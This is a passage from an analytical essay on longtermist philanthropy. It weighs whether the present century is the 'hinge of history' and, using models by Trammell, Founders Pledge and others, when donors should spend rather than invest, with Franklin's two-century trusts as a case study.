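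In his chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but he would count the reasons for this as evidence instead of building them into the prior, as Ord does. Both approaches should give the same posterior, provided nobody counts the same reasons twice. The more important question is how much being early raises the probability, and MacAskill thinks Ord's method raises it too much.

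Someone unsure whether to use the uniform prior or Ord's should end up closer to Ord's. If you have 90 per cent credence in a uniform prior of one in 100,000 and 10 per cent credence in Ord's prior of 5 per cent, the average is about 0.5 per cent. That is about 500 times the uniform prior and within the range MacAskill gave as his posterior. To keep the prior tiny, you have to be almost certain that Ord is wrong, and the problems with his formula don't justify that much certainty in the uniform prior.

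One commenter averaged several simple patterns that influence might follow over time. After allowing for the fact that causes come before effects, the commenter gave a probability of more than 50 per cent that the most influential moment is in the past, and 2 per cent that it is in the next ten centuries. A donor can ignore the past, so the 2 per cent should be divided by the remaining probability, which is less than 50 per cent. This gives more than 4 per cent for the ten centuries, or about 0.4 per cent for each, before considering any evidence about particular technologies.

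### The growth of knowledge

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the prior. He thinks people have become more influential through history, mainly because they have learned more, and he expects future generations to learn more still. If the trend continues, later people will be more influential than we are.

In his clearest comparison, MacAskill would rather a well-educated European in 1600 had passed their money on to us. That person believed witches could summon storms and mice grew from piles of straw, and thought slavery was part of the natural order. They didn't know about the threat from asteroids or supervolcanoes and couldn't have done anything about it.

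The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, because by 1970 pioneers of computing had identified possible risks from AI. But scientists only developed the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, only became a serious field after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill expects us to be missing ideas that are just as important. This wouldn't justify saving forever, since learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to influence.

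The historical record provides less evidence about whether now is the hinge than it seems to. *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history* points out that we have little reason to think the year 700 was more influential than the year 600. That leaves only a few jumps as evidence, from hunting and gathering to farming, industry and computers. A curve of influence that peaks this century would also look the same up to now as one that peaks in the year 5000.

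Mogensen points out that MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past, and says little to show that people in the past were more influential than those before them. MacAskill's argument therefore relies on the present being exceptional, which the self-sampling assumption was supposed to make us doubt.

Mogensen also thinks the argument is based on the wrong trend. A donor today has to choose between spending and investing, so the relevant trend is in the difference between the good each does. Suppose a unit of direct spending did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 now, while the good done by investing a unit rose by the same amount. Then the past trend is no reason to prefer saving. This objection seems logically right to me, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's point about ignorance. If we are likely to learn a great deal in the next few decades, that is still a reason to save some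 money until then.

### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in ways that should raise our credence that now is the hinge. He grants Parfit's point that living on a single planet is dangerous. The population is tiny compared with what an interstellar civilisation could support, so any given sum is a larger share of all resources. Messages can also reach almost anyone immediately, whereas a signal to the nearest star takes about four years.

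He thinks these facts support a major increase from the prior, but not enough to make the hypothesis likely. An asteroid is a poor example of the danger of living on one planet, because the annual chance of a major collision is about one in a hundred million and many mammals survived the one that killed the dinosaurs. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned AI, and a second planet would give little protection against that. People might also remain on Earth, or at least in the solar system, for many thousands of years, in which case the single-planet argument applies to all those centuries, not just this one.

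MacAskill doubts that now is the hinge, but he considers rapid growth the best argument that it is. The world economy has been growing at about 3.5 per cent a year, and this can't last. Even at 2 per cent a year, the economy in 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth means people are discovering technologies quickly, so they are more likely to find one that decides the future.

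MacAskill says that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, we should have at least a 10 per cent credence that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, that is only 0.1 per cent for this one. This figure is probably too low, since growth may slow long before the 10,000 years are over, but it shows that the argument leaves much of the case for this century unproved. Rapid change also makes long-term plans less reliable, which could reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future.

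### MacAskill's later work

MacAskill has since put more emphasis on what could happen this century. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought and part of the series *Better Futures* (2025), he describes events this century that could affect how good the future is, as well as whether humanity has one. The essay sets a demanding standard for such effects. They must be ones that could easily have gone otherwise, last about as long as the effects of extinction, and make a predictable difference to the value of the future.

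This changes the emphasis without retracting the earlier view. It adds ways that missing an opportunity now could be very bad, which supports the first premise of the asymmetry argument. But even if this century offers all those opportunities, a later one could offer better ones. MacAskill drew the same distinction in 2019, when he wrote that even at an enormously influential time, the obvious strategy would be to pass resources on to a later time that was even more influential.

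Roussos and colleagues found no definition of the hinge that met all their criteria, so there may be no single probability for everyone to estimate. The table gives the main figures with the person or period each one concerns. It omits Shlegeris and Häggström because their arguments don't produce a particular number.

| Position | Credence | Who or when | Prior or posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 10²⁴ people to come | 1 in a million trillion | A person, among the top million | Prior |
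| MacAskill, 10¹⁴ people to come | 1 in 100 million | A person, among the top million | Prior |
| Mogensen, 10% chance that this generation is the last | At least 1 in 77,000 | A person, among the top million still to come | Prior |
| Average of 1/N, counting past people | Just under 1% at most | This century | Prior |
| Equal chances for the next ten centuries | 10% | This century, compared with the next nine | Prior |
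| Ord | 2.5% or 5%; above 10% with evidence | A decisive event this century | Both |
| MacAskill in 2019 | 0.1% to 1% | This century | Posterior |
| Many longtermists MacAskill knew in 2019 | Above 30% | This century | Posterior |
| MacAskill, from fast growth | At least 10%, if the link with growth is 10% likely | A period of 10,000 years | Posterior |

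## What is lost by acting urgently if the hinge comes later?

A donor can ignore the past, so anyone who thinks that now is probably not the hinge has to think that some later time probably is. This is a problem for the second premise of the asymmetry argument, which says that a false alarm does little harm. Defenders reason that our actions matter enormously if now is the hinge and much less if it isn't. But saving is also an action, and if the hinge comes in 2126 and money saved today can be spent then, what we do today may matter just as much as if the hinge were now.

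The objection is that if the hinge hypothesis is false, the high stakes come later, and urgent spending now leaves fewer resources for when they are most needed.

Suppose a unit of resources does 100 units of good if spent at the hinge and 5 if spent at any other time. If savings keep their full value, saving when the hinge is now (a missed hinge) loses 95 units, and so does spending now when the hinge comes later (a false alarm). The threshold credence for spending now is then 50 per cent, and there is no asymmetry. Now suppose savings have only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the later hinge. Saving for it is worth 10 units in expectation, so a false alarm loses only 5. A missed hinge loses 99.5, and the threshold falls to about 4.8 per cent. The stakes at the later hinge are the same in both cases, and a false alarm loses less in the second only because the savings would probably not have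 lasted.

### Lost compounding

In a comment under the original post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere made the related objection that acting urgently gives up compound returns, particularly if later generations reason in the same way. A late start reduces the final sum by the same proportion however far away the hinge is, even if people have many years, perhaps millions, to invest for it, as defenders had said. At a real return of 5 per cent, a pound invested thirty years late ends up worth less than a quarter of what it would have been, whether the hinge comes in 200 years or 300. If what matters is the fund's share of the world economy, and returns are one percentage point above growth, the loss is only about a quarter.

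Later savings don't necessarily replace the ones we spend. If people in 2056 would have saved anyway, their money would have added to ours. Defenders of acting urgently could reply that later funds may be so large that ours would hardly matter. That might happen if concern for the long-run future spread faster than our savings grew, but nobody can count on it.

Chappell accepted Sempere's point but called it a minor quibble. It is a large qualification for someone who puts the chance that now is the hinge at 10 per cent, because that leaves a 90 per cent chance that the hinge comes later.

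Founders Pledge, which advises its members on their giving, found an asymmetry in the opposite direction. Its *Investing to give report* (2020) considers a donor who can give away $1 million now or invest it for ten years first. The invested money could end up achieving nothing, but in the best cases it does many times as much good as it would today, mainly because researchers have found better uses for it. The report estimates that investing has a 70 per cent chance of doing more good than giving now, and that it does nine times as much good on average. It adds that investing rules out only the option of giving now, while giving now rules out all the others.

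The figure of nine is an average of ratios, which can mislead when the value of giving now is itself uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that now is the hinge. If it is, Mary's money does 100 units of good now or 10 later, a ratio of 0.1. If it isn't, the money does 1 unit now or 10 later, a ratio of 10. The average ratio is about 5 in favour of waiting. But giving now does 50.5 units of good in expectation and waiting does 10, so Mary should give now. Each ratio sets the value of giving today at 1, which hides the possibility that giving today is worth far more than usual. The asymmetry argument is about that possibility, so the report's average can't refute it. The point about options still holds, since money Mary has spent can't go to a hinge she discovers later.

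### Franklin's two hundred years

The loss from a false alarm therefore depends on whether resources last. The best-known test began in 1784, when the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour wrote a parody in which the American statesman Benjamin Franklin favours leaving money to grow for hundreds of years and then spending it on utopian projects. Franklin liked the idea, and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790.

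The cities were to lend the money at interest to young married tradesmen under 25. *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, which Swett prepared for Boston's city archives, quotes Franklin's forecasts. After a hundred years, each £1,000 would have grown to £131,000. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, growing it to £4,061,000. These sums imply interest of 5 per cent a year, the rate MacAskill uses in his example of a fund that grows 17,000-fold, although Franklin made no allowance for inflation.

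Both trusts lasted the full two centuries. In 1990 Boston's held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, a gap that the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn (2023) attributes to different management. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) compares the combined $6.5 million with Franklin's forecast of $36 million, which makes the final sum less than a fifth of what he planned. If the trusts had paid out the planned share after the first century, average growth of 4.1 per cent a year instead of 5 would explain the whole shortfall.

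Boston also had trouble spending the money. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891, and although they lost, the case prevented the city from dividing the fund on schedule. In 1894 the managers paid $329,300 to the city treasurer for a technical school, but the money stayed there while people argued over who had the authority to use it. A court ruled in 1903 that the city's aldermen had not inherited the powers of the town officers named in the will, and it appointed new managers the next year. The school finally opened in 1908, seventeen years after the suit. A fund saved for the hinge of history could miss a short hinge if it were delayed that long.

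The purpose changed as well. The cities loosened the restrictions, and according to Mental Floss, more than 7,000 medical students in Boston received loans between 1960 and 1990. Franklin might well have approved, since a trust that could lend only to young married craftsmen would have become less useful as the city changed. But a donor saving for the hinge needs trustees who will adapt to new circumstances without losing interest in the long-run future, and the freedom that allows them to adapt also allows them to lose interest. In Philadelphia, part of the money helped to create a science museum, which received another $850,000 after the trust's second century. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* says this gift supported a building campaign that added an IMAX cinema and an atrium.

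Franklin's task was also easier than a patient longtermist's, because he fixed the dates in advance and nobody had to decide whether the right moment had come. His trusts are famous partly because they survived, so we can't infer from them how often such plans fail.

### Estimates of yearly losses

*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (Dickens 2020) collects rough figures for how often savings fail to reach the causes they were meant for. One danger is expropriation, when a government seizes assets. Among 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, only Russia and China seized the assets of all investors in the country, both after communist revolutions. Weighting the countries by stock market size gives a risk of about 0.05 per cent a year.

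Value drift, when the people in charge stop sharing the founder's aims, is a bigger problem. Philip Trammell took what he called a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions from the past thousand years. For those that had clear values and were meant to last, he tentatively put the combined rate of expropriation and value drift at 0.5 per cent a year. Individuals drift much faster. In a 2018 survey, 40 per cent of people who had pledged to give to charity did not report keeping the pledge, though some may have kept it without reporting it. From this and two other small sources, Dickens estimates that about 10 per cent of individual donors in the effective altruism movement drift away each year.

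The table shows the chance that savings would survive if each rate stayed the same.

| Yearly rate of loss | After 30 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (expropriation alone) | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% (long-lived institutions) | 86% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10% (individuals) | 4% | Under one in a billion | Practically zero |

These are chances of survival, not expected values, since a surviving fund will usually have grown. The rates may also change. Dickens suggests that institutions could learn to preserve their values better, and that those that do will gain power over those that don't.

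Donors can also reduce the risk of losing everything by splitting their money between funds in different countries. If ten funds each have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, and their failures are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one survives. On average, though, the donors still lose 63 per cent of the funds. A collapse of the world economy, or a loss of interest across the whole movement, could destroy all ten at once.

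Founders Pledge found that the survival of funds and values mattered least of the three factors in its model, because a well-designed fund could avoid most of the risk, for example by being legally required to give its money to charities. That seems reasonable over ten years. But such a requirement would not have helped much in Boston, where the law protected the money but took years to settle who could spend it.

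### How far away is the hinge?

A false alarm does the most damage if the hinge is only a few decades away. An institution's savings would probably last until a hinge in 2056, and at a real return of 5 per cent they would have grown more than fourfold. People who had spent everything by 2036 would have only twenty years to rebuild. They could raise money again, but they might not be able to replace experienced staff or win back politicians' support.

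People who spend urgently might also not notice that they acted too early. One commenter on careers adviser Ben Todd's post about patient longtermism claimed to be perhaps the most prominent defender of the hinge view in effective altruism. The commenter thought that the key period had already lasted 75 years and would end within a few centuries, but that more important times might still be 100 years away. Someone with this view could see several quiet decades pass without finding any reason to stop spending.

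Less is lost if the later hinge involves the same danger. Suppose donors fund research on engineered pandemics because they expect the worst danger in the 2030s, but it comes in the 2050s. Much of the research would still be useful, and some of it might have been impossible to do in a hurry. But if the danger in the 2050s comes from a technology that nobody has yet imagined, the donors will have spent their money too early and on the wrong problem.

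If the hinge is a few centuries away, the answer is less clear. At Trammell's rate, savings have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, and Franklin's trusts lasted that long but still fell far short of his plan. There would be time to raise new money and train new people several times over, though not to recover the lost compounding. There would also be more time to notice the mistake, if people knew what to look for.

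That may be difficult, because Roussos and colleagues found that attempts to define the hinge precisely gave no guidance anyone could act on. Surviving a dangerous decade doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, since people may have been lucky or the urgent work may have succeeded. A prediction with a date is easier to check. Someone who acts urgently because they expect a value lock-in by 2050 can decide now to reconsider in 2050, but someone who believes in a time of perils that might last 300 years has no such date.

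If the hinge is a million years away, acting urgently now would lose almost nothing, unless it did permanent damage. At a loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year, savings would have practically no chance of lasting that long. Even at a rate a thousand times lower, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. Compound growth couldn't make up for this indefinitely, because MacAskill's own argument that the world economy can't keep growing at 2 per cent for 10,000 years applies to investments too. People would also have plenty of time to discover that they had acted too early, and to rebuild.

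Defenders argue that little is lost in a false alarm because savings rarely last and people have a long time to save again. These reasons support each other less well than they seem to. If savings rarely last, most of those extra years are useless for saving, and only the final century or two before the hinge matters. If savings do last, the extra years are valuable, but so is the money we would have saved today. The premise that little is lost is therefore strong if the hinge is many thousands of years away, uncertain if it is a few centuries away, and weak if it is a few decades away. A donor who thinks the hinge is probably soon, but not quite yet, has the most to lose from a false alarm.

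### Credibility, political capital and rash acts

Acting urgently can use up credibility as well as money. If a group warns of a disaster in the 2030s and it doesn't come, people may ignore the group in the 2050s, even if the warning was reasonable. An accurate warning of a 10 per cent chance of disaster will be followed by no disaster nine times out of ten, but the public may remember only that the disaster never happened. Groups can protect themselves by stating the probability openly and saying in advance what would change their minds. That is harder for people who have decided to act as if now is the hinge, because a campaign that admits it is probably wrong is less likely to persuade a government to do anything drastic.

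Unlike money, most political capital can't be saved. A minister who owes a campaigner a favour may be out of office in five years, so keeping that favour for a hinge in 2226 is pointless. Using up political capital now is a serious loss only if the hinge comes while the same people, or their immediate successors, are in power. Reputations last longer than favours, but probably not for many centuries.

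Rash acts can do harm even if the hinge is far off. In the speech that MacAskill quotes, Li Si made an asymmetry argument for war. He urged his ruler to destroy the feudal lords at once, warning that if the ruler hesitated, the lords would recover and form an alliance, and nobody could ever conquer them afterwards.

People who fear a missed hinge could make similar mistakes with better motives. They might persuade governments to give a new authority sweeping, permanent powers over a dangerous technology because there seemed to be no time to design anything better. If that authority then imposed its own values on everyone, a false alarm would have caused a value lock-in. The loss would be as great as from a missed hinge, and perhaps greater, since the people at the real hinge would have had better knowledge and more time to think. Defenders of the argument therefore can't treat F as small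 for actions like these. The second premise is much more plausible for spending on research or stocks of medical equipment than for actions that nobody can undo.

### What urgent work leaves behind

Urgent work done too early may also help people at a later hinge. When MacAskill wrote his chapter, astronomers had detected all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95 per cent of those larger than 1 kilometre. Even if asteroids turn out to have nothing to do with the hinge, people in later centuries will still have the catalogue and the methods for finding more. A government would also find it harder to seize knowledge that thousands of people have copied than to seize a fund. But some knowledge goes out of date, and research on one design of weapon or computer may be useless after fifty years.

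Institutions can last too. The school that Boston built with Franklin's money was still training people long after 1908, while the rest of the fund stayed in trust. A commenter on *Investing to Give* (Hoeijmakers 2020), the forum version of the Founders Pledge report, asked whether Franklin's gift would have done more good if spent on the best causes of his day. No one knows, but the comparison should include any lasting effects that spending would have had.

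Trained people are perhaps the most valuable legacy if the hinge is near. Another commenter argued that many very able people work on less important problems because they have never thought about which problems matter most. Recruiting them now might bring in more talent and money than an investment fund could earn. Hoeijmakers replied to the first commenter that many gifts have lasting effects, but a gift works like an investment only if its beneficiaries later direct their gains to the best opportunities available by then. An expert on pandemics is a much greater asset for a later hinge if they are able and willing to move to another danger when the evidence changes.

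Patient longtermists also want much of what urgent projects produce, such as knowledge and trained people, so these by-products help defenders of urgency less than they first appear to. Todd lists global priorities research, movement-building and developing useful skills, alongside saving money, as the main things patient longtermists would do. If urgent projects lose little in a false alarm because of their by-products, a patient donor would have funded the best of them anyway. A donor who acts urgently in a false alarm loses the difference between those by-products and what the same money could have achieved if spent on them directly.

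Reducing extinction risk, unlike saving, also makes a later hinge more likely to happen at all. If the risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent a year, the top of Dickens's range, humanity has a 67 per cent chance of surviving for 200 years. Halving the risk throughout those 200 years would raise the chance to 82 per cent, but ten years of spending can't be expected to do that. Even if the spending halved the risk for those ten years, the chance would rise by less than one percentage point if the effects ended with the spending. But savings are useless after extinction, so even this small gain has to be subtracted from the loss from a false alarm.

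## How low can the probability be before waiting is better?

When defenders proposed the asymmetry argument in October 2025, they gave no figure for the probability below which people should stop acting urgently. They admitted that 10 per cent is very different from 0.1 per cent, and suggested finding the answer by simulation. Researchers would assign probabilities to the ways influentialness might rise and fall, add assumptions about investment returns and value drift, and simulate many random futures to see which rate of spending did best. The defenders thought Philip Trammell's model of patient philanthropy would be a good starting point.

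### Trammell's model

The model is for a donor deciding how much of a fund to spend each year. The good done at any time depends on the sum spent and on influentialness, as in the formula that MacAskill took from Trammell. The donor adds up the good done at all times, after applying a discount rate. Trammell's donor is "patient", meaning that they care just as much about people who live later, so the discount rate covers only the yearly chance that the money will become useless or serve some other purpose, through extinction, expropriation or value drift.

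Economists describe diminishing returns by a number, η (eta). When spending rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra pound falls by about η per cent. If η is 1, value is logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Suppose that the fund earns a return of *r* a year, that the discount rate is δ, and that influentialness never changes. The best share of the fund to spend each year, in a formula that *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* credits to Trammell, is then:

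(*r*η − *r* + δ) / η

If the return is 5 per cent and the discount rate is 0.5 per cent, a donor with logarithmic value should spend 0.5 per cent of the fund a year, which leaves the fund growing at 4.5 per cent. If returns diminish faster, with η at 2, the best rate is 2.75 per cent. If η is below 0.9, the formula gives a negative rate, so the donor always does better by waiting another year.

A steady fall in influentialness of 1 per cent a year has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. A hinge is a peak rather than a steady trend. With logarithmic value, the donor should divide today's money between periods in proportion to how influential each one is after discounting. At a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, the next decade gets about 5 per cent of the money if it is no more influential than any other. It gets 34 per cent if it is ten times as influential as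 every later decade, and 84 per cent if it is a hundred times as influential, so even a donor who is certain that now is the hinge should save some money for later.

The model's answer is less clear for a time of perils, when the discount rate is high now but will fall. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* compares two reasonable ways to represent this. If the rate declines gradually, the donor should spend at only a slightly higher rate today than in the long run. If the world jumps from one level of risk to another, the best spending rate today can equal today's discount rate.

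*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concluded that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, partly because other donors are usually less patient. If those other donors are already spending quickly on a cause, an extra pound will do more good after their money has run out. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) found that in the simplest cases the patient donor spends nothing early on and the impatient donor spends nothing later. The smaller the patient donor's initial share of the money, the more that donor gains from being patient, with no upper limit on the gain.

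The wait can be very long. In a forum discussion, Phil Trammell considered a narrow cause with two donors who start with equal funds, one patient and one with ordinary impatience. He thought the patient donor should begin spending after about fifty years. A donor who wanted to increase human consumption in general would have to wait until the fund was a large fraction of the world's wealth, perhaps after a thousand years. Trammell added that such a fund would probably never grow that large, although waiting would still have the highest expected value.

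### This decade or this century?

In a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell said he would still invest rather than spend now if the next 400 years were all equally influential and far more influential than any later time, because a fund would be much larger in year 350. Spending now is justified only if this year or this decade is special, not just this century.

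The probability that matters to a donor is therefore the chance that the opportunity will be gone before the savings could be spent on it. In the earlier example, this century had a 10 per cent chance of containing the hinge, and this decade had only a 1 per cent chance. A donor who can keep money safe for ten years should compare the 1 per cent with the threshold.

Trammell also pointed out that danger can raise the return on saving. If everyone knows that there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, lenders will want about one percentage point more in interest, since they may not survive to be repaid. Savers then get some compensation for the risk, but only if lenders notice the danger. Trammell thought interest rates had not risen much during the Cuban missile crisis because people didn't know how dangerous it was. A time of perils is therefore a stronger reason to spend now if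 few people recognise it.

### Has anyone run the simulations?

No one appears to have published the simulations that the defenders proposed. The nearest attempt is older and deals only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive and wants to maximise the chance that it goes well. The funder can buy safety research or influence over AI developers, and invest whatever is left. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the next achieve a lot, and the last achieve little again.

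Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5 and 35 per cent of their capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3 per cent. The highest figure was for a world where safety is hard and AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, and the lowest was for the same difficulty but an even chance by 2050. They also ran random simulations to find strategies that did well in many different worlds, and those strategies also involved spending faster.

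A similar model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gave much lower figures. The highest spending rate was 3 per cent a year with a median date of about 2050, and 5 per cent with a median ten years away. With a median a hundred years away, the donor should spend nothing for the first fifty years.

The difference arises partly because the two models value leftover money differently. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, so money that remains afterwards is worth nothing. In the other model, leftover money can still do good if humanity survives. An earlier draft of that model gave it no value, and the donor in that draft spent much more each decade, sometimes everything. The asymmetry argument also depends on assuming that leftover money has no value. A donor who thinks only about missing the present opportunity will always want to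 spend quickly, and has a reason to wait only if later opportunities have some value too.

Neither model can give the threshold credence for the hinge hypothesis, because both assume that one particular event will be decisive and leave only its date uncertain. But an extension of the first model comes close to measuring the asymmetry. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considered funders who were nearly certain of the wrong date for AGI and then switched to the right plan. Those who had expected AGI too late gained 40 per cent from the switch, and those who had expected it too early gained 20 per cent.

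Acting too patiently is the worse mistake here, but only about twice as bad. If both percentages applied to the same starting chance of success, waiting would be better below a probability of about 33 per cent. The starting chance is probably lower when AGI comes soon, as there is less time to prepare, so the real gap between the two mistakes may be smaller. For someone with a credence of 1 per cent to favour acting urgently, acting too patiently would have to be 99 times as bad.

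A full simulation would also need an estimate of how the cost of reducing existential risk will change over the coming centuries. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, another forum post, notes that there is no simple model or empirical finding for this. More computing power wouldn't help much, since the result would mostly depend on the pattern the researchers assumed.

### A simple threshold

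A much smaller model can at least show which assumptions matter. The one below is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a published result. It has only two possible hinges, one now and one at a known later date, and resources do negligible good at any other time.

The net growth factor, *G*, is the number of units that one unit saved today is expected to provide at the later hinge, after investment returns and all losses. A unit does 1 unit of good if used at the later hinge and *k* units of good if used now, when now is a hinge. For now, we assume constant returns, so the thousandth unit does as much good as the first.

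Spending a unit now does *k* units of good if the hinge is now, so its expected value is *pk*, where *p* is the credence that the hinge is now. Saving it does *G* units of good if the hinge comes later, so its expected value is (1 − *p*)*G*. Acting urgently is better when *pk* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as:

*p* > *G* / (*k* + *G*)

This is the earlier rule about losses, where *k* is the loss from a missed hinge and *G* is the loss from a false alarm. The table lists some thresholds for two hinges that matter equally (*k* = 1).

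| Later hinge | Yearly growth and losses | *G* | Threshold credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 30 years | 3% net growth | 2.4 | 71% |
| In 200 years | 1% growth, no losses | 7.3 | 88% |
| In 200 years | 1% growth, 0.5% chance of loss | 2.7 | 73% |
| In 200 years | 1% growth, 2% chance of loss | 0.13 | 11% |
| In 1,000 years | Shrinking by 1% | 0.00004 | 0.004% |

In the first three rows, the asymmetry is reversed. A false alarm is worse than a missed hinge, because the money would have grown and then done just as much good per unit. A donor would have to think now is probably the hinge before acting urgently. In the last row, savings almost never reach the later hinge, so even MacAskill's lowest estimate of 0.1 per cent is more than enough to justify acting urgently.

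The growth figures allow for the rising price of influence. If that price stayed constant, a 5 per cent return over 200 years would make *G* about 17,000 and the threshold 99.99 per cent. The 0.5 per cent chance of loss is Trammell's rough estimate for long-lived institutions. Even with that chance of loss, the threshold is far above any credence that sceptics of the hinge hypothesis would accept.

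Someone with a credence of 1 per cent should act urgently only if *G* is below about 0.01. This means their savings would have to shrink by more than 14 per cent a year if the hinge is 30 years away. The threshold is 2.3 per cent a year for a hinge 200 years away, and just under 0.5 per cent a year for one 1,000 years away.

People who think the hinge is a few decades away therefore have a better reason to save money than people who think it is a thousand years away, even though they might seem to have more reason to hurry. The forum post *Patient vs urgent longtermism* reaches a similar view. It tentatively recommends spending over saving to both groups, but slightly less strongly to those who expect the critical time to be soon.

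#### Uncertain losses

The low thresholds in the table assume that the donor knows how quickly savings disappear. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell explained why uncertainty about this loss rate favours investing. If the rate could be high or low, most of the expected value comes from the cases where it is low, because the funds then survive and compound.

The effect is large. In the fourth row of the table, the chance of loss is 2 per cent a year. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 0 or 4 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but the savings now have an even chance of being completely safe. *G* rises from 0.13 to 3.7, and the threshold from 11 to 79 per cent.

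The thousand-year case is even more sensitive. If there is a 1 per cent chance that savings would keep their full value for a thousand years, *G* is at least 0.01 and the threshold is about 1 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent. That is the top of the range MacAskill gave for his own credence. Defenders of urgency therefore need to be nearly certain that money won't last a thousand years, which a few long-lived foundations and religious institutions make difficult to justify.

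#### Unequal hinges

The two hinges may not matter equally. With *G* at 2.4, a person whose credence is 1 per cent should act urgently only if a unit does at least 240 times as much good at a hinge now as at one in 30 years. A unit could do more good now if few people are working on the problem or the danger is greater, but it could do less if people in 30 years know better what to do.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for AI. It considers scenarios in which AI research is automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and recommends multiplying the probability of each scenario by how much good one could do in it. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Trying to prevent a takeover in the 2027 scenario would then do as much expected good as in the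 2035 one only if people could reduce the risk by 30 to 50 per cent more.

The later date also leaves time for resources to grow. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year, which would multiply its resources two to six times over eight years. But the note concludes that people who can already do useful work have the most influence over takeover risk if the date is early, because there would be no time to train others, and that donors have more influence if it is later, because projects can't use huge sums at short notice. So the same person could have good reason to work urgently now but wait to donate.

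### Diminishing returns

Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, objected to Trammell's point about uncertainty. In the futures where savings survive and grow, he said, the donor is also very rich, so an extra pound does less good. Trammell agreed that this matters, but replied that donors are also unsure how fast returns diminish, and that most of the value of saving comes from cases where returns diminish slowly.

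The small model can include this. Suppose that value is logarithmic at both hinges, and that the hinges matter equally. A donor has a budget of 1 and spends a share *x* of it now. The rest grows to *G*(1 − *x*) by the later hinge, where other people will supply resources of *R* whatever the donor does. If nobody else spends anything now, the donor should choose *x* to maximise:

*p* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*R* + *G*(1 − *x*))

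At the best division, moving a little money from one hinge to the other makes no difference to the expected good. This gives:

*x* = *p*(1 + *R*/*G*)

If the result is greater than 1, the donor should spend everything now. A donor with a credence of 10 per cent should spend 10 per cent of the budget now if *R* is zero, 20 per cent if *R* equals *G*, and all of it if *R* is nine times *G*.

When *R* is zero, *G* disappears from the formula and the donor spends a share equal to their credence. High returns are no longer a reason to wait, because doubling the fund adds the same amount of good whatever the fund's size. With constant returns and a 71 per cent threshold, the same donor would have saved everything.

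The formula also shows that if returns are constant, defenders of the asymmetry argument gain nothing by claiming that people will have plenty of time to rebuild their resources after a false alarm. A pound saved today then does the same amount of good whether it joins an empty fund or one worth billions, so losing it is just as bad. Future wealth makes a false alarm less harmful only if returns diminish, or if spending today leads people to save more later than they otherwise would have.

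But diminishing returns apply to the present too. If other people are already spending an amount *a* now, measured as a fraction of the donor's budget, the best share becomes:

*x* = *p*(1 + *R*/*G*) − (1 − *p*)*a*

Other people's spending therefore lowers the best share by (1 − *p*)*a*. For example, the donor with a 10 per cent credence should spend 20 per cent when *R* equals *G* and others spend nothing. If others spend a tenth of the donor's budget, the share falls to 11 per cent. If they spend more than about 22 per cent of that budget, the donor should save everything.

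Most donors have budgets far smaller than either *a* or *R*, so they can usually put all their money into one option without affecting the returns much. The choice again depends on a threshold, and a small donor should act urgently if *p* is greater than *aG* / (*R* + *aG*). The threshold is 50 per cent if other people's resources at the later hinge equal what their present spending would have grown to, 10 per cent if those resources are nine times as large, and 1 per cent if they are 99 times as large.

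For a small donor who thinks now is unlikely to be the hinge, the case for urgency therefore depends on the later hinge attracting far more money than the present one, even after allowing for growth. That could happen if the danger became obvious and governments took over the response, but it would not if concern for the long-run future faded.

If value grows with the logarithm of spending, the first pound spent at a hinge is infinitely valuable. So when nobody else is spending, a donor should always spend something now, even if their credence that now is the hinge is only one in a trillion. This exaggerates the value of small sums, because real projects often have a minimum size, and a few pounds spent on preventing a pandemic may achieve nothing.

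### Waiting to learn

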